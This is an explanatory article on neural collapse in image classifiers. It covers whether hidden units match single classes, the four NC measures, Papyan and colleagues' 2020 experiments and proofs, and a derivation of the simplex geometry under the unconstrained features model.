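# Neural collapse and whether single network units correspond to single classes

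## Hidden units, classes and what a one-to-one match would mean

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, car or tree. Before choosing a class, the network converts the picture into a series of lists of numbers. If training continues well after the network gets every training picture right, the last of those lists tends to become nearly the same for all pictures of a class. Researchers call this neural collapse. Neural collapse does not mean that each number in the list stands for one class, with one number high for cats and another for cars, though it can suggest that idea. The idea also combines several different claims.

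### The parts of a classifier

A network consists of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The layers between the picture and the final scores are the hidden layers. A unit is one position in a hidden layer's list, and the number at that position is the unit's activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. For a whole layer with inputs x, weights W and biases b, this gives

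h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe the effect geometrically. Each unit cuts the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. On one side the unit is on and passes its weighted sum forward; on the other it is off and outputs zero.

In a fully connected layer, each unit (often called a "neuron") takes every number in the previous layer as input. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, meaning one small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture to produce a map of where some pattern occurs. Classifiers commonly average each map into a single number before the last step.

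The activations of the last hidden layer are the last-layer features. A final linear classifier reads them and computes one score per class, again as a weighted sum plus a bias, but without a ReLU. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities by the rule

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, car and tree, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

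Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a tree. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so training can always lower it further, even when the network already classifies every training picture correctly. Developers usually add weight decay, a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

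The output units match the classes by construction. Training compares the first score with the label "cat", the second with the label "car", and so on. It doesn't assign hidden units to classes in this way. The cross-entropy loss depends on hidden units only through the final scores, so two networks with very different hidden activations can have exactly the same loss. Whether hidden units match classes therefore has to be measured.

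### Four claims about units and classes

Suppose that a unit "serves" a class if it is active on pictures of that class. Someone who proposes that hidden units stand for classes might then mean any of the following:

- Each unit serves at most one class.
- Each class has a single unit.
- Both of these hold, so that units and classes are in one-to-one correspondence.
- The network needs the unit in order to recognise the class.

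One-to-one correspondence means each unit responds to exactly one class and each class activates exactly one unit. A layer with more units than classes can satisfy this only if the surplus units stay inactive and we leave them out of the count.

The table below describes four imaginary layers, each with four units. The entries under a class are the activations of units 1 to 4, in order, for a picture of that class.

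| Layer | Cat | Car | Tree | Each unit serves at most one class? | Each class has a single unit? | One-to-one? | Unit 1 needed for cat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| D | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | no | no | no | yes |

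In layer B, no unit responds to more than one class, but two units respond to cats. If an experimenter sets unit 1 to zero (an ablation), the network still recognises cats through unit 2. So a unit can respond only to cats without being necessary for recognising them. In layer C, cat and car share their only unit, but a linear classifier with suitable biases can tell them apart by how strongly the unit responds. In layer D, every active unit responds to two classes. Unit 1 is still necessary for recognising cats, because without it a cat picture leaves only unit 2 active, and that pattern fits car just as well.

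Even a perfect one-to-one match, as in layer A, does not guarantee that each unit is necessary. Without unit 1, a cat picture produces only zeros, so the final classifier's output depends entirely on its biases. If the bias for cat is the highest, the network will still classify the picture as a cat. The "yes" in the last column assumes that no class has this advantage. In a real network, only an ablation can show whether a unit is necessary.

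### Units, directions and concepts

Layer D also shows why looking only at single units can be a mistake. Adding the activations of units 1 and 2 and subtracting that of unit 3 gives 2 for cat and 0 for both car and tree. A weighted combination of units, read as one quantity, is called a direction. This direction picks out cats perfectly, although no single unit does. The final classifier computes each class score in the same way, as a weighted combination of all the last-layer features.

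A unit might also respond to things other than classes. A concept here is any property of the input that a person can name, such as an object, a part of an object, a texture, a colour or a class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a standard way of attaching concepts to units. They assembled a large set of pictures in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions and marked the regions above that level. They then divided the area that these regions share with a concept's regions by the total area that the two cover. If the ratio exceeded 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for the concept. If a unit passed this test for several concepts, they kept only the best match. A unit labelled "lamp" may therefore respond to other things as well,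 even though lamps fit it best.

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One example of a polysemantic unit that Black and colleagues give is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. A monosemantic unit can still respond to a concept that several classes share. Bau and colleagues mention an object classifier unit that detects bicycle wheels. In a network with separate classes for mountain bikes, tandems and unicycles, such a unit could help identify all three.

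Whether units correspond to single classes affects how useful it is to label them. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that if every unit were monosemantic, understanding a network would mean characterising its units and their connections. If many units are not monosemantic, a unit's label can leave out other things that activate it.

### Local and distributed codes

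"Local code" and "distributed code" are older terms for describing these alternatives. In a local code, a single unit is enough to identify a thing. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's definition, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, also requires that the unit not contribute directly to the representation of anything else. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* defines a distributed code as one in which a category can be identified only from the activity of several cells, and the patterns for different categories overlap. Layer A is a local code and layer D is a distributed one. Layer B falls between simple versions of the two, because cat has more than one unit but shares none of them with other classes.

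Neuroscientists have argued about this since the 1960s using the term "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, in which a surgeon removes the cells that encode a patient's mother, and the patient still understands what a mother is but loses all associations with his own. Recordings from epilepsy patients later revealed neurons that come close to the idea. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe one that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Even so, they reject the hypothesis of one cell per concept. They cite estimates that each such neuron helps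 to encode between 50 and 150 people or objects, and that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help to represent any one of them. They regard both figures as upper bounds, partly because the experimenters chose pictures that mattered to the patient. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, showed a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* disputes that such findings count against grandmother cells. It argues that the recorded neurons and grandmother cells are the same kind of cell, since in both cases one can assign a meaning to the activity of a single neuron.

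Experimenters cannot show a patient every possible picture, so a neuron that seems to respond to one person may also respond to others they never tested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that artificial networks largely avoid this problem, because researchers can run them on a whole data set. Researchers still disagree about what these networks contain. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) lists some who report grandmother cells, others who find object detectors that fall short of that standard, and others who stress distributed codes.

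### Why single units might be special at all

It is not obvious that single units should represent anything in particular. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a two-layer network with no ReLU, which computes W₂W₁x. If we multiply the hidden activations by a rotation matrix O, each new activation is a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo this exactly by using W₂O⁻¹ in place of W₂, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The network still computes the same function, but every hidden unit now measures something different, so there is no reason to care what any particular unit does in such a network.

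ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose a layer has two units, and two pictures give weighted sums of (1, 1) and (1, 2) before the ReLU. These numbers are all positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and later layers can tell the pictures apart. If we first rotate the sums by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The ReLU then returns (0, 1) for both pictures, so no later layer can tell them apart.

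In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear changes a later layer can always compensate for. For ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the units, multiplying each unit by a positive number, and combinations of the two. None of these mixes one unit with another. They also tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten classes. They transformed the weighted sums in one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

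A rotation after the ReLU is different because the next layer can undo it. Bau and colleagues used such rotations to test whether the concept labels they had found were specific to the units or would appear in any direction. They randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar decline in ResNet-50, a later classifier. The decline disappeared, as their theory predicted, when they trained the network without the ReLU on the outputs they were examining. That version also had far fewer interpretable units before any rotation.

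These two results are good evidence that units are special because of the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments with activation functions built around axes that seldom coincide with the units, the activations lined up with those axes rather than with the units.

The ReLU just before the last-layer features is the most obvious reason to expect single units there to have any particular meaning. The final classifier gives no such reason, because it is linear and can undo any rotation of the features without changing the sum of its squared weights or, therefore, its weight decay penalty.

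*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis". It argues that asking whether a unit is interpretable only makes sense where such a basis exists, but that training may still place concepts along directions that mix several units. When a layer represents more concepts than it has units, which is known as superposition, at least some concepts must lie along such directions.

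## What neural collapse is and how it is measured

The terminal phase is the part of training after the error on the training pictures has reached about zero, while the loss keeps falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, recorded the last-layer features of image classifiers through this phase and found four changes that tended to occur together:

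- **NC1:** The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- **NC2:** The class means spread out until they are all equally far from their common centre and from each other.
- **NC3:** The weights that the final classifier uses for a class come to point in the same direction as the mean of that class, measured from the common centre.
- **NC4:** The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is closest.

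They named the whole process neural collapse. Two unrelated problems have similar names. Representation collapse is a failure of self-supervised learning (training without labels) in which a network gives nearly the same vector to every input, losing the information that distinguishes them. Model collapse is the decline of generative models when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Xie and Hu (2026) contrast it with neural collapse in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

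### Measuring the four properties

Suppose there are C classes, each with the same number of training pictures, and the last hidden layer has p units. Let h_ic be the feature vector of picture i in class c. The class mean μ_c is the average of these vectors over the class, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G.

NC1 is about how much the pictures of one class differ. Papyan and colleagues measure it with two covariance matrices, one for the spread within classes and one for the spread between class means:

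Σ_W = average over i and c of (h_ic − μ_c)(h_ic − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over c of m_c m_cᵀ

The diagonal entries of each matrix are the variances of single units, and the other entries show how pairs of units vary together. NC1 means that Σ_W goes to zero. The size of Σ_W is hard to interpret by itself, however, because doubling every feature would quadruple it without making the classes any harder to tell apart. The usual measure is therefore a ratio:

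Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that ignores directions in which the class means do not differ. The measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between them along each main axis of the spread between class means, then sums these ratios and divides by C.

Because the measure uses a pseudo-inverse, it counts only variation along the directions spanned by the centred class means. It can therefore reach zero while the layer's activations for pictures of the same class still differ. With ten classes, the centred means span at most nine directions, so in a layer of 512 units, variation within a class along at least 503 directions has no effect on the measure.

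NC2 has two parts. The centred class means have equal lengths, and every pair of them has the same cosine:

‖m_c‖ = ‖m_c′‖ and cos(m_c, m_c′) = −1/(C − 1) for any two classes c and c′.

A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. C vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(C − 1). If C vectors of length one all have the same cosine with each other, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos, which cannot be negative. This limit is −1 for two classes, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.001 for a thousand, so with many classes the centred means are almost at right angles. Papyan and colleagues measure how unequal the lengths of the centred means are by dividing their standard deviation by their average. They measure the angles by averaging the gap between each cosine and −1/(C − 1).

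For NC3, put the centred class means side by side as the columns of a matrix M, and let the rows of W be the classifier's weight vectors, one per class. NC3 means that the two matrices are the same apart from their scale:

Wᵀ/‖W‖ = M/‖M‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure is the squared distance between the two sides. It is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 if the weights and means are at right angles overall.

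NC4 measures how often the network and the nearest-class-mean rule classify a picture differently. Given the picture's feature vector h, the network chooses the class with the highest score, w_c·h + b_c, and the nearest-class-mean rule chooses the class whose mean μ_c is closest to h, as measured by ‖h − μ_c‖. NC4 is the share of pictures on which they disagree. Papyan and colleagues computed it on test pictures, while the review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) computes it on training pictures.

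A low value on one measure does not establish the other properties. *CÆNL* (2026) notes that ratios like the one for NC1 measure how compact the classes are, but not the angles between means, the alignment of the weights or the agreement with the nearest-mean rule.

### A three-class example and the simplex

Take a layer with three units and three classes whose means are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This is layer A from the previous section without its idle fourth unit. The three vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, which makes them an orthogonal frame. Their global mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and subtracting it gives the centred class means:

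(2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each of these has length √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.816. Multiplying any two entry by entry and adding the results gives −1/3. Dividing that by the squared length, 2/3, gives a cosine of −1/2, which is −1/(C − 1) for three classes. The example therefore satisfies NC2 exactly. The centred means point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners.

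Suppose that the pictures of each class scatter around their mean with a variance of 0.01 in every unit, independently across units. The triangle lies in a plane, so the class means differ in two directions. The variance between class means is 1/3 in each direction, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.01 ÷ (1/3) = 0.03. Adding the two ratios and dividing by the three classes gives an NC1 of 0.02. Scatter that raises or lowers all three units together does not count toward NC1, because the class means do not differ in that direction.

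A triangle is the three-cornered case of a simplex, here meaning a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. The four-cornered case is a regular tetrahedron. The vectors from the centre of such a shape to its corners form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Papyan and colleagues define a standard version as the columns of

S = √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − (1/C)11ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. For three classes, these columns are the centred means above, stretched to length one. The general version is

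M = αUS,

where α is any positive number and U is any matrix with p rows and C columns whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by U places the shape in the space of the p units and can turn it to face any way, without changing a single length or angle.

NC2 fixes where the class means lie relative to each other but not relative to the units, so it allows any rotation. In the example, each unit happens to correspond to one class, but a rotated triangle also satisfies NC2.

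### How NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2

Papyan and colleagues proved that a classifier whose features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly must also satisfy NC3 and NC4, provided that its final weights and biases are the best ones for those features. Their simpler proof uses the squared-error loss, which penalises the squared difference between each score and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The proof treats the features as fixed and starts from a formula for the best final classifier that Webb and Lowe published in 1990:

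W = (1/C) MᵀΣ_T† and b = (1/C)1 − Wμ_G,

where Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total covariance. The argument then has four steps.

1. By NC1, Σ_W is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/C. Substituting this into the formula gives W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)†, and this is the pseudo-inverse of M.
2. By NC2, M stretches vectors by the same factor in each of the C − 1 directions on which it acts. (In technical terms, its non-zero singular values are equal.) The pseudo-inverse of such a matrix is its transpose times a constant α. Therefore W = αMᵀ, which is NC3.
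3. With these weights and biases, the score of class c is α m_c·(h − μ_G) + 1/C. The term 1/C is the same for every class, so the classifier chooses the class with the largest m_c·(h − μ_G).
4. The squared distance from h to the class mean μ_c is ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2m_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖². The first term does not depend on the class, and by NC2 neither does the last. The class with the largest product in step 3 is therefore also the class with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

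In the three-class example, α is 1, the rows of W are the centred class means, and every bias is 1/3. A feature vector at the first class mean, (1, 0, 0), gets the scores 1, 0 and 0, which match the targets exactly. The less clear vector (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) gets about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03. Its squared distances from the three means are 0.42, 0.62 and 1.42, so the highest score and the nearest mean both give the first class.

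In this example, a classifier with the identity matrix as its weights and no biases would give the same perfect scores at the three class means, but its weights would not be proportional to the centred means. "Best" must therefore mean the solution with the smallest weights, which is the one Webb and Lowe's formula selects. The squares of its weights add up to 2, compared with 3 for the identity matrix. NC3 depends on this preference for small weights.

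Papyan and colleagues give a second proof for the cross-entropy loss, which the experiments in the 2020 paper used. This proof relies on an earlier theorem about fixed features that a linear classifier can separate. As gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss on such features, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest possible weights that keep the correct score ahead of every other score by a set amount. Under NC1 and NC2, the max-margin classifier's weights are again proportional to the centred class means.

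Both proofs assume NC1 and NC2. Explaining why these two properties arise requires a theory in which the features can also change, such as the unconstrained features model, which treats the features as free variables.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, ranging in difficulty from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. They adapted the depth of each network to the difficulty of the dataset. To give every class in a dataset the same number of training pictures, they discarded some pictures from MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet. They didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as shifted or flipped ones.

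They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay. They tried 10 learning rates for each network on ImageNet and 25 for each network on each of the other datasets, which made 30 + 450 = 480 trained models. For each of the 21 pairs of dataset and network, they selected the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

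They defined the terminal phase as starting at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. They did not require 100% because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images, which can prevent a network from ever reaching it.

As training progressed, the lengths of the centred means became more equal, their cosines approached −1/(C − 1), and the weights moved towards the means. The NC1 measure kept falling well after the terminal phase had begun. The share of test pictures on which the classifier and the nearest-mean rule disagreed tended towards zero. These results are strong evidence that networks of this kind, trained in this way, commonly tend towards neural collapse. But balanced classes and unaltered pictures are favourable conditions, and the experiments don't show how much the result depends on them.

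### Does collapse make a classifier better?

Papyan and colleagues claim that the geometry improves generalisation, robustness and interpretability. To support the claim about generalisation, they compare each network's test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase with its test accuracy in the last epoch. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
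|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Training past zero error raised accuracy in 18 of the 21 cases. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The mean gain was 0.50, but most of the total comes from three large gains. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, two of the three networks got worse: ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%.

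The comparison has two further weaknesses as evidence about collapse. First, the researchers chose the learning rate by test error in the last epoch, which favours that epoch. Second, other things besides collapse change late in training. For example, the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold twice during each run, which can itself improve accuracy.

Later experiments changed the amount of collapse directly. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with an extra loss term that favored loosely clustered classes. Their measure of clustering divides the variance within each pair of classes by the squared distance between the two class means and adds up the results, so a low value means tight, well-separated classes. With the extra term, the value rose for most of training, and the angles between class means moved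 far from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as in ordinary training.

They also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks can memorise the training examples long before they generalise to new ones. Clustering began during memorisation, before the network could solve new examples.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, obtained a similar result with a different method. They trained a network on MNIST using a series of mixtures of two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which apply weight decay differently. As the mixture moved towards Adam, the measures of NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy barely changed.

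Both sets of experiments used small datasets, so they don't rule out that collapse helps on larger ones. But they're better evidence than the 2020 comparison because they varied collapse itself. They indicate that a network can generalise well without collapse.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Papyan and colleagues proved that a simplex ETF makes errors as rare as possible if each feature vector is its class mean plus a little random noise, equally strong in all directions, and the means cannot exceed a fixed length. The result helps with new pictures only if their features also land near the right class mean. Han and colleagues note that it would be easy to construct a network that collapses its training set perfectly but places new pictures near the wrong means.

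To test robustness, Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to a picture that alters the predicted class. They applied it to 100 test pictures for each pair of dataset and network and divided the size of the change by the size of the picture. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few pairs must account for most of the average gain. Like the accuracy figures, these come from comparing two points in the same training run.

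The measurements of neural collapse did not cover interpretability. Collapse makes the last step of classification easy to describe, since the network assigns each input to the nearest of C evenly spaced points, one per class. But it doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute the features or what any single unit responds to.

### How close to zero counts as collapse

In theory, the measures approach zero as training continues indefinitely, but in practice they level off above it. Zhao and colleagues, who trained networks more than 3,900 times with different optimisers and settings, note that there is no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed. In one run that followed the 2020 set-up, a small ResNet trained on FashionMNIST with SGD ended with values of 0.05 for NC1, 0.29 for NC2 and 0.35 for NC3, which were 99%, 63% and 75% lower than before training.

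At an NC1 value of 0.05, FashionMNIST features from the same class are tightly clustered but not identical. The dataset has ten classes, so the nine ratios of within-class to between-class variance add up to 0.5, or about 0.056 each on average. The square root of that average is about 0.24, so the typical spread within a class is still about a quarter of the spread between class means.

The NC3 values appear to be unsquared distances, since the percentages imply a starting value of about 1.41, the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length one. If so, a value of 0.35 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94 between the weights and the means.

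The properties also do not always occur together. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3 value, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.01 for NC1, 0.14 for NC2 and 0.49 for NC3. The NC1 and NC2 values were slightly lower than in the best SGD run, but NC3 was higher than that run's 0.13. They call this partial neural collapse. It doesn't contradict the 2020 proofs, which assume exact collapse of the features and an ideal final classifier.

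Zhao and colleagues report that Harun, Gallardo and Kanan took NC3 values of around 0.5 as evidence that AdamW produces collapse. Zhao and colleagues reject this reading because the sum of the classifier's weight vectors grew during training in their own AdamW runs. Under NC3 that sum must be zero, since the centred class means always add up to zero.

Differences between formulas add to the difficulty. Kothapalli's measure of NC3 multiplies the weights by the class means and compares the resulting scores with the pattern of a simplex. This measure can be zero even when the weights and means are not aligned, because the weights can compensate exactly for means at unequal angles.

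NC4, agreement with the nearest-mean rule, is the least informative of the four properties. Zhao and colleagues found that it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other measures had fallen, so it is poor evidence for the rest of neural collapse.

### Where else collapse occurs

Researchers have since looked for collapse outside the balanced image datasets of the first study. Zhao and colleagues report that their preliminary results on vision transformers, a different kind of image classifier, largely agree with those on convolutional networks. The symmetry can break down when classes differ in size. Han and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which the means of the smallest classes merged.

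A related effect occurs in regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied six datasets covering robot movement, simulated driving and the estimation of age from photographs. The features came to lie almost entirely in a space with one dimension for each number to be predicted. For a single number, such as age, that space is a line. The effect appeared with a small amount of weight decay but not without it.

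*Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions, and uses the name "action collapse" for it. Language models choose the next piece of text from a vocabulary that usually contains far more items than the last layer has units, and a simplex with that many corners does not fit. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala and Andreeva, 2026), collapse still occurs when classes greatly outnumber dimensions, but the class vectors form other geometric figures. The paper adds that almost all research so far has dealt with cases in which the simplex fits.

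The task may also favour a different arrangement. In modular arithmetic, the classes are numbers that follow one another in a circle, like the hours on a clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that this circular structure determines how networks represent the numbers. A simplex would instead place every pair of numbers equally far apart.

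## Why training produces collapse

The 2020 proofs assume NC1 and NC2, and explaining why these properties arise requires explaining how training moves the features. In a real network, the features depend on millions of weights across many layers, so their movement is very hard to analyse. Most theorists therefore use the unconstrained features model, which drops every layer except the final classifier and lets training adjust the features directly.

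### The unconstrained features model

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version that is close to ordinary training. There are C classes with n training pictures each, so N = Cn pictures in total, and training minimises

(1/N) Σ CE(Wh_ic + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the sum runs over all training pictures, and H is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors h_ic. The three λs are positive numbers that set the strength of the penalties. Training can adjust the weights W, the biases b and every feature vector freely. The only information about a picture in the formula is its class label.

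The main argument for this simplification is that a large network can approximate almost any function, so it can place its training pictures almost anywhere in feature space. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) give the same justification in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*. The penalty on features needs a separate argument, because ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of all layers, not the features. Zhu and colleagues point out that small weights in the earlier layers also keep the features small if the inputs are bounded, so a penalty on the features is a rough substitute for weight decay in those layers.

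Zhu and colleagues tested both arguments. They replaced every label in CIFAR10 with a random one, and sufficiently wide networks still reached zero training error and their features still collapsed. They also trained a ResNet18 with penalties on the features and the final classifier instead of the usual weight decay on all layers. Collapse looked much the same, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.60% to 99.57% on MNIST and from 78.42% to 77.92% on CIFAR10.

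### Deriving the simplex

Zhu and colleagues prove that every global optimum of the model is collapsed. They find a lower bound for the loss and work out when the loss can reach it. The derivation below follows the same plan and leaves out the biases at first.

Take a picture of class c with scores z_1 to z_C. Its cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(z_j − z_c)).

Call the correct score minus the average of the wrong scores the picture's margin, m. Jensen's inequality states that if a function curves upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The exponential function curves upwards, so the loss is at least

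g(m) = log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)),

and it equals g(m) only if all the wrong scores are the same. The function g curves upwards too. Applying Jensen's inequality again, this time across pictures, shows that the average loss is at least g(m̄), where m̄ is the average margin. The two are equal only if every picture has the same margin. Since g falls as the margin grows, the lowest possible loss comes from the largest possible average margin.

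If vectors could have any length, there would be no largest margin, because doubling all the weights doubles it. The penalties prevent this by making length costly. Suppose that the squared lengths of the weight vectors add up to A and those of the feature vectors to B. The average margin is

m̄ = (1/((C − 1)n)) Σ_{i,c} (w_c − w̄)·h_ic,

where w̄ is the average of the C weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is largest, for given total lengths, when every h_ic is the same positive multiple of w_c − w̄. A non-zero w̄ wastes length, because subtracting it leaves shorter vectors. The best choice is therefore w̄ = 0, which gives

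m̄ ≤ √(AB) / ((C − 1)√n).

The margin reaches this limit only if h_ic = t·w_c for every picture, where t is a positive number shared by all classes. The right-hand side does not depend on i, so all pictures of a class have the same features, which is NC1. The features of each class also point in the same direction as its weights, which is NC3.

The simplex follows from the condition that the wrong scores are equal. For a picture of class c, the score of class j is t·w_j·w_c, so any two different weight vectors must have the same dot product, q. The weight vectors add up to zero, so the dot product of w_c with their sum is also zero:

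‖w_c‖² + (C − 1)q = 0.

This holds for every class, so all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The weight vectors therefore form a simplex ETF, and so do the features, which are multiples of them. Biases do not change the result, because when classes are equally large, the biases cancel out of the average margin and are all equal at the optimum.

The C vectors of a simplex ETF add up to zero, so they span only C − 1 dimensions. The layer therefore needs at least C − 1 units, which is two for three classes and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes at least C units, one more than this minimum.

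The last step is to find the lengths of the vectors. For a given product AB, the total penalty is lowest when λ_W·A = λ_H·B, which makes t equal to √(λ_W/(nλ_H)). Setting the slope of the objective to zero then gives each wrong class a probability of √(nλ_Wλ_H). If this number is 1/C or more, the penalties are so strong that all the vectors shrink to zero.

For example, take three classes with one picture each, and set both penalties to 0.05. The correct class gets a probability of 0.90 and each wrong class gets 0.05. The weight and feature vectors all have length 1.39, the correct score is 1.93 and the wrong scores are −0.96. If the vectors had the same length but those of different classes were at right angles, the wrong scores would be 0 and the probability of the correct class would fall to 0.77.

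The derivation shows why weight decay matters. Differences between pictures of the same class add to the length of the features without increasing the average margin, so a penalty on length removes them. Without a penalty, the vectors can keep growing, so the loss can approach zero with any arrangement that separates the classes. Consistent with this, *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) cites earlier work in which networks trained without a penalty fitted the data but did not collapse.

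### Whether training finds the optimum

An optimum explains the result of training only if training can reach it. In most problems of this kind, gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Zhu and colleagues proved that the model has no such minima if there are more units than classes and the classes are equally large. At every point where the slope is zero, either the solution is a collapsed global optimum or the loss decreases in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start therefore almost always ends in collapse.

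This suggests that the choice of optimiser should matter little. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss), all of their collapse measures fell towards zero with each optimiser. In Zhao and colleagues' later runs with AdamW, however, the weights and class means never fully aligned. One possible reason is that the theorem describes only a penalised loss, and AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of following the slope of such a loss.

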